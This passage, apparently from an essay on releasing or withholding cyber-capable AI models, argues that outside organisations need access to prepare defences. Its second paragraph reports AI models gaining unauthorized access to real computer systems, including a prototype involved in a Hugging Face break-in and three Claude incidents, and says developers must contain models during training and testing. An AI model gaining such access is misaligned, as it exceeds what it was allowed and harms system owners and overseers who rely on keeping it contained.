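One reply to the stricter position is that AI developers cannot examine most of the world's software themselves. Banks, hospitals and online shops run private code that they may not be willing or allowed to hand over, and they know better than an AI company which flaws matter most. If other developers release similar models anyway, these organizations would face the new attacks without a chance to prepare.

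A model can also cause harm without being released. One of the models in the Hugging Face break-in was a prototype that OpenAI had no plans to release. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Withholding a model prevents misuse by customers, but the developer still has to contain it during training and testing.
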